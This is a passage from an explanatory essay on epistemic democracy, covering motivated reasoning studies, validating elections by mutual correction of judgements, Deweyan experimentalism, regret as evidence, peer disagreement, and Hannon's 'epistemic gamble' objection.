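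A likely reason is that these people pay more attention to what their party's leaders say. Friedman similarly argued in the exchange with Caplan that people who gather a lot of political information tend to keep whatever fits their ideology. He said he would prefer to be ruled by "open-minded ignoramuses". But some of the errors may be partisan cheerleading, because well-informed partisans are the most likely to know which answer makes their party look good.

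People may also choose a side first and learn the arguments afterwards. In the 2000 presidential campaign, the candidates argued constantly about whether to privatise part of Social Security, and by election day people's views on this closely matched their votes. But Gabriel Lenz, whose findings Bartels summarises, found that few people had changed their vote because of the issue. Most of those who learned the candidates' positions had adopted the position of the candidate they already supported. If voters do this, their factual knowledge isn't helping them to decide, and a quiz about the campaign mainly measures how closely they followed it.

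A well-known experiment seemed to show that skill with numbers makes the problem worse. Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and two colleagues gave 1,111 Americans made-up results from a trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The results suggest that the cream does harm, because 75 percent of the people who used it improved, compared with 84 percent of those who didn't. Someone who noticed only that 223 is the largest number might conclude that the cream works. As one would expect, people who were better with numbers were more likely to get the right answer.

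Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about crime in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. For some, the correct reading was that the ban reduced crime, and for others that it increased crime. People did better when the correct answer suited their politics, by about 45 percentage points among the most numerate partisans and about 25 points among the least numerate. If this is how people think about politics, a voter exam that rewarded skill with numbers would select the people who are best at using that skill for their own side.

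Later researchers have mostly failed to find this extra bias among numerate people. In a 2020 study, Paul Connor and colleagues gave western Europeans a similar problem about immigration. People again did worse when the data contradicted their political outlook, but the most numerate were not more polarised. Emil Persson and colleagues published their analysis plan before repeating the original experiment, and reported in 2021 that they could not reproduce the effect of numeracy. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample chosen to represent the American public.

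Even where partisans do treat unwelcome data differently, they may not be reasoning badly. Someone who has read ten good studies finding that gun bans reduce crime has a reason to check an eleventh for mistakes if it finds the opposite, while someone who has read none has no reason to be surprised. Well-informed people can therefore disagree because of what they have read, as well as because of party loyalty.

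The failed replications weaken an argument against epistocracy, because they make it less likely that an exam would select unusually biased people. But they don't supply an argument for it, since numerate people in the 2023 study were no less partisan than others. They are mildly good news for democrats who want schools to teach more statistics. Students who learn to compare 75 percent with 84 percent will make fewer mistakes about skin creams and probably about tariffs. There is now little reason to fear that the lessons will make them more partisan.

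## Judging procedures and decisions together, or doing without proof of reliability

Even if checking elections requires knowing which decisions were right, and knowing that requires a reliable procedure, we could still use rough judgements about elections and decisions to correct each other. Alternatively, we could defend democracy without trying to show that it is reliable.

### How thermometers improved

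Williams takes the idea of mutual correction from Hasok Chang's history of temperature. According to Chang, scientists escaped the circle between thermometers and temperatures without finding a starting point they could be sure of.

At first, people could judge temperature only by touch. They then noticed that liquids expanded when the liquids felt warmer, and built thermoscopes, instruments with a liquid that rose and fell but no numbered scale. The main reason to trust a thermoscope was that it usually agreed with touch, but people could then use it to correct touch. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in a bowl of lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope gives the same reading wherever you put it in the bowl, which is a good reason to think that what your hands feel is wrong.

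Scientists needed fixed points to number the thermometer's scale, so they marked the level that the liquid reached in boiling water and built the scale around it. Thermometers marked this way were precise enough for scientists to discover that boiling water isn't always equally hot, since the reading changed with the vessel and with the air dissolved in the water. They then replaced boiling water as the fixed point with the steam above it, which gave steadier readings.

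Chang calls this process "epistemic iteration". Scientists could never compare a thermometer with the true temperature, so they could tell only that their measurements fitted together better than before. Williams follows Chang in treating this better fit as the measure of success. Julian Reiss adds that once a thermometer does everything chemists want, they can stop worrying about whether it shows the true temperature.

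### A war and an election

Williams suggests that epistemic democrats could do something similar with expert research. Some experts would study the votes and debates in an election, and others would study the results of the decisions it led to. He illustrates this with an imaginary war and election to avoid arguments about real ones.

Suppose voters elect a government that promises to invade a neighbouring country. Most people think the war is justified, because newspapers have reported that the neighbour is building chemical weapons. They also think the election went well, because turnout was high and the press was free. Then inspectors find no weapons, and people start to doubt that the war was right, which gives them a reason to look at the election again. Researchers discover that every newspaper had relied on the same government briefing and that fear had dominated the debate. People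 now have less reason to trust the voters' other choices, such as a cut in pensions.

Research could also have the opposite effect. If a careful study found that voters had been well informed and had heard both sides, someone who thought the war was a disaster would have a reason to reconsider.

A calculation shows how much one judgement can affect the other. Suppose an observer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the election was good, meaning that the majority gets 90 percent of decisions right, and a 20 percent chance that it was bad, meaning that the majority gets only half right. If she becomes certain that the war was wrong, the chance that the election was good falls to 44 percent (0.08 out of 0.18). If she has no other evidence about the pension cut, her confidence that it was right falls from 82 to 68 percent.

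But a second observer, who starts with the same figures and is certain that the war was right, should raise the chance that the election was good to 88 percent. Two people can therefore follow the method perfectly and end up further apart than they began. The chemists mostly avoided this because they could agree on the height of the mercury.

### Would citizens trust the verdict?

Williams thinks his proposal is attractive but much harder to use in politics than in chemistry. Citizens would need a reason to believe the experts. They might think the experts are doing their best but that nobody can judge a whole democracy well, since this involves many more variables and moral judgements than checking a thermometer. They might also suspect bias. Academics who want promotion have a reason to confirm what their colleagues already believe, and some experts may serve outside interests that would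 gain from a particular verdict.

This worry is much stronger for an overall verdict than for the findings behind it. If researchers say that every newspaper used the same briefing, a suspicious citizen can compare the briefing with the newspapers. No citizen could make a similar check of a finding that the election was 80 percent reliable.

Another difficulty is that published verdicts may change how people vote. Williams borrows the philosopher Ian Hacking's term for this, "interactive" knowledge. Bad news about elections might discourage conscientious voters, and good news might encourage them to study the issues, so either verdict could help to make itself true. Or bad news might shock voters into paying attention, and good news might make them complacent. In both cases, the verdict changes the next election, not the one the experts studied, so it may become out of date without having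 been wrong, like a cholesterol test result after the patient changes her diet.

### Could everyone agree on a mistake?

A set of beliefs can fit together and still be false. In 1959, Swiss men voted by about two to one against letting women vote in national elections. A panel of male experts who thought politics was men's business might have found that the campaign was open, the count was honest and the voters were well informed, and they would also have thought that the voters chose correctly. Comparing their judgement of the procedure with their judgement of the decision would not have exposed their mistake, because both rested on the same assumption.

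Chemists had some protection against shared mistakes because their instruments could contradict what they all expected. For example, a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer that agree at the freezing and boiling points differ by several degrees in between. Political facts can also upset expectations, as when inspectors find no weapons. But no instrument reading will contradict a moral assumption that everyone shares.

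Other people can challenge such an assumption, as many Swiss women did. In 1971 the all-male electorate approved women's suffrage by about two to one. So whether a society finds its moral mistakes probably depends more on whether people who disagree can make themselves heard than on how carefully experts compare their judgements.

### Policies as experiments

Elizabeth Anderson gives this kind of dissent a central place in *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006). She compares the jury theorem and Hong and Page's theorem with the model of John Dewey, an American philosopher who thought that societies solve their problems by experiment. She prefers Dewey's model because it explains the value of diverse participants, of combining voting with discussion, and of feedback through regular elections and protests. On this view, passing a law is like starting an experiment, and citizens report how it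 is going. If majorities were almost infallible, as the jury theorem predicts under its assumptions, arguing after the vote would have little point.

Schwartzberg describes Anderson's example of a pollution law. Whether the law reduces pollution is a question of fact. But citizens decide democratically that pollution is a public problem, how much it matters, and how to assess the results. The standard of success is therefore partly independent of the democratic process and partly a product of it.

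Schwartzberg objects that if the aim is to find the truth, the lack of feedback in the two theorems counts against them only if it makes groups less reliable. This is a fair point, since someone still has to show that feedback improves decisions. Feedback probably helps most when people can feel a policy's effects and know what caused them.

The steel tariff would fail this test badly. If it costs each household $60 a year, a country of 50 million households pays $3 billion, or $600,000 for each of the 5,000 jobs. But most households wouldn't notice $5 a month, while everybody in the mill towns would notice if the mill closed. Workers who lost their jobs at a car-parts factory might never learn that the tariff was to blame. Protests help a small group that knows what it is losing, but not households or workers who are unaware of their losses.

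### Does regret show that a decision was wrong?

According to Fuerstein (2019), in *Epistemic Democracy Without Truth*, Dewey thought that a decision succeeds if people are satisfied with its practical results after informed reflection, and that there is no further fact about whether it was correct. Fuerstein's main example is same-sex marriage in the United States. In 2004, Americans opposed it by 60 to 31 percent, and by 2019 they supported it by 61 to 31. The arguments for equality had been available since at least the 1960s. Fuerstein thinks that people changed their minds largely because they had lived in a society where gay people were more visible and had more rights.

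If Dewey was right, lasting approval after reflection makes a decision successful. But if a whole society can be wrong, approval and regret are evidence of whether a decision was right only if people regret wrong decisions more often than right ones. Suppose a decision has a 50 percent chance of being wrong, and people come to regret 70 percent of wrong decisions and 20 percent of right ones. If they regret this one, the chance it was wrong rises to about 78 percent. If they regretted right and wrong decisions equally often, the chance would stay at 50 percent. To learn how often they regret each kind, we would need to know which decisions were right, so the lack of an answer key is a problem here too.

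Knowing why people regret a decision can help us judge whether it was a mistake. In March 2003, about seven in ten Americans told the Pew Research Center that going to war in Iraq was the right decision. By 2018, 43 percent thought so, and 48 percent thought it was wrong. One likely reason is that the weapons stockpiles the government had warned about did not exist. Regret for this reason is good evidence of a mistake, because anyone can check that the belief in the stockpiles was false.

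Regret about the war's length and death toll is harder to interpret. If the war had ended within a month, many more people might have kept approving of it, even if the case for starting it had been just as weak. The poll also left out Iraqis, who suffered most of the deaths.

Majority opinion can even reverse without anyone changing their mind. In the Brexit referendum, about 52 of every 100 voters chose Leave. Suppose seven of every 100 have since died, 60 percent of whom had voted Leave, and seven young people have replaced them, three-quarters of whom favour Remain. Support for Leave would fall to just under 50 percent.

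Opinion can also change because people get used to things. Someone who opposes same-sex marriage can say that Americans have merely grown comfortable with a mistake. To answer this, supporters have to point to something people learned, such as that same-sex marriages did not do the harm to other people's marriages that some had predicted. Such reasons are better evidence for their view than the change in the polls.

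### Why listen to people who disagree?

Instead of looking for better evidence of reliability, Peter argues that deliberation can be valuable even when we can't tell whether it leads to correct decisions. One of her examples, adapted from the philosopher David Christensen, concerns two friends who are equally good at arithmetic and split a restaurant bill. One works out that they owe £26 each, and the other £28. Since neither has a reason to think that the other is more likely to have made the mistake, both should become less confident. (If one of them had said £280, more than the whole bill, the other could have ignored it.)

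Peter thinks a political dispute can be like this on a much larger scale. Suppose two people have studied the same evidence on a minimum wage. One concludes that it will significantly increase unemployment, and the other that it won't. Experts, politicians and families are divided in the same way, and neither side can show that the other has made a mistake. Each person then owes it to the other to give their opinion some weight. Peter calls this mutual accountability, and argues that a discussion in which people respond to each other properly has value even if it makes their beliefs less accurate.

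This argument doesn't require an answer key. Suppose two people are equally likely to be right about yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so each has a 50 percent chance of being right. This is true whether they are right 80 percent of the time or only 30 percent. So as long as they are equally reliable, they can know that they should be less confident without knowing how reliable they are.

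But the calculation also suggests that accuracy matters more than Peter allows. The friend's answer of £28 deserves attention because it is a sign that £26 may be wrong. Two people who disagree have good reason to be modest, but that is no reason to expect a vote among such people to produce the right answer.

Peter accepts this limit. She thinks when nobody has the authority to say which decision is correct, a decision is legitimate if and only if it comes from an appropriate process of deliberation. Where experts know the answer, as with the stability of the bridge, she sees no epistemic case for a vote. Her view is hard to apply to the steel tariff, because voters must judge both its effects, which economists may know, and its fairness, which economists can't settle, in a single vote.

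In *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, Peter also objects that epistemic democrats tend to treat lasting disagreement as a sign that one side is wrong. Continued argument may instead draw attention to something nobody yet understands well. Epistemic democrats could accept this, since someone who is wrong about a tariff may still notice a problem everyone else has missed.

### Citizens as judges

Schwartzberg proposes an alternative she calls "judgment democracy". It drops the independent standard of correctness from Cohen's framework but keeps the idea that voters express judgements, which public debate can improve. Voters may judge what is good for everyone or just for themselves. A steelworker who votes for a tariff to keep their job is voting in Schwartzberg's sense, though not in Cohen's.

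The argument for counting these judgements equally draws on the political scientist Robert Dahl, who argued from the premises that everyone's interests deserve equal consideration and that each adult is the best judge of his or her own interests unless compelling evidence shows otherwise. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron adds that we have no direct access to objective values, only people's opinions about them. Majority rule respects the people who hold those opinions by giving each of them the same weight. Schwartzberg also thinks that political decisions should respond to reasons, and a coin toss can't do that.

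She has good reason to want to avoid claims about reliability. If democracy's authority came from getting things right, we would need to be very confident that it gets them right. But Dahl's second premise is itself a claim about competence, even if he treats it as a presumption. The premise is also most plausible when people are judging their own interests, but a vote on the tariff affects other people's interests too. If everybody judged only their own interests, the vote would show how many people expected to lose but not how much. A household that expected to lose $60 would count as much as a worker who expected to lose a job.

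A critic might also ask what makes one judgement better than another if there is no standard of correctness. Schwartzberg could answer that people can improve their judgements by their own standards. A steelworker who learns that the tariff will close the factory where his daughter works may decide that he judged badly before, whether or not anyone else agrees on what he should want. However, such improvement doesn't guarantee that the majority will treat a minority fairly.

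In *Before and After Epistemic Democracy*, Horn (2025) thinks that elections should show what people want, so that governments can try to provide it. He gives up even the idea that votes are judgements about what is correct. He assumes equality from the start, following the philosopher Everett Hall, who proposed that whatever one person freely chooses is as good as what anyone else freely chooses. We could still ask whether a badly worded ballot had misrepresented people's wishes, but not whether those wishes were correct. This avoids the problem of validation entirely, but it also makes it hard to say what mistake a majority makes when it votes to oppress a minority. Horn notes that fear of such majorities was one reason theorists abandoned this approach.

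### Fair but disastrous

Other philosophers defend democracy because it lets citizens live together as equals. Williams replies that a democracy could treat its citizens as equals and still start unjust wars, allow avoidable famines and wreck its economy. Incompetence on that scale would make such a democracy hard to accept. So people who value democracy for its equality should also want to know how competent it is.

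This is convincing, but it requires much less than epistemic democrats usually promise. Someone who values equality could defend an equal vote for everyone as long as the results aren't catastrophic, without claiming that voters usually choose the right tariff.

She would still have to say how bad the results could get before equality stopped being enough, and what should replace democracy if they got that bad. A dictatorship would sacrifice equality and, judging by the record on famine, might well cause more disasters. Williams's objection would be much more troubling if some other system were known to prevent disasters better than democracy.

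### Is relying on reliability a gamble?

Some theorists think it is reckless to base democracy's legitimacy on its reliability. If voters turned out to be incompetent, people who had accepted this argument would have to give up on democracy. Hannon, in *Betting Democracy on Epistemology*, calls this objection "the epistemic gamble". It threatens only some of the positions that he distinguishes:

| | Democracy tends to get things right | Democracy does not tend to get things right |
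|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy requires this tendency | Epistemic democracy | Possibly epistocracy |
| Legitimacy does not require it | Democracy is legitimate for other reasons, and its reliability is a bonus | Democracy is legitimate for other reasons despite its mistakes |

People in the top row are the ones taking a risk, because new evidence about voters could move them from the left column to the right. They could avoid it by treating reliability as just one of democracy's merits, but Hannon says they would then no longer be defending democracy on epistemic grounds.

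Hannon isn't a conventional epistemic democrat, but he thinks the objection fails. People who value democracy for its results should be willing to replace it if something else demonstrably produces better ones. They have good reasons to care about results, because political decisions affect whether people can feed their families and care for the sick. An argument also isn't unsound just because its conclusion is unwelcome. Hannon gives the example of Peter Singer's argument that well-off people must give away much of their wealth to prevent deaths from poverty. The many people who dislike its conclusion still have to find a fault in the argument. Landemore similarly suspects that critics who fear where the epistemic argument might lead are engaged in motivated reasoning.

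This is a good answer to anyone who rejects epistemic democracy only because it might turn out badly for democracy. It is less reassuring about how people would use the theory. A president who lost an election could say that the voters were too misinformed for the result to count. Estlund could reply that one bad decision doesn't cancel the authority of a generally reliable procedure. But the president could claim that misinformation had made the whole system unreliable, and there is no agreed record of right and wrong decisions with which to refute this.

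Hannon also assumes that evidence could show another system to be better, but nobody knows how to get such evidence about ordinary moral disputes. Epistemic democrats are therefore unlikely to be proved wrong on those questions, but they can't show that they are right either. This is a serious problem for Estlund, who requires public justification. Someone who requires only that democracy *be* reliable could still call it legitimate, but would have to admit that its citizens may never be able to find out whether it is.
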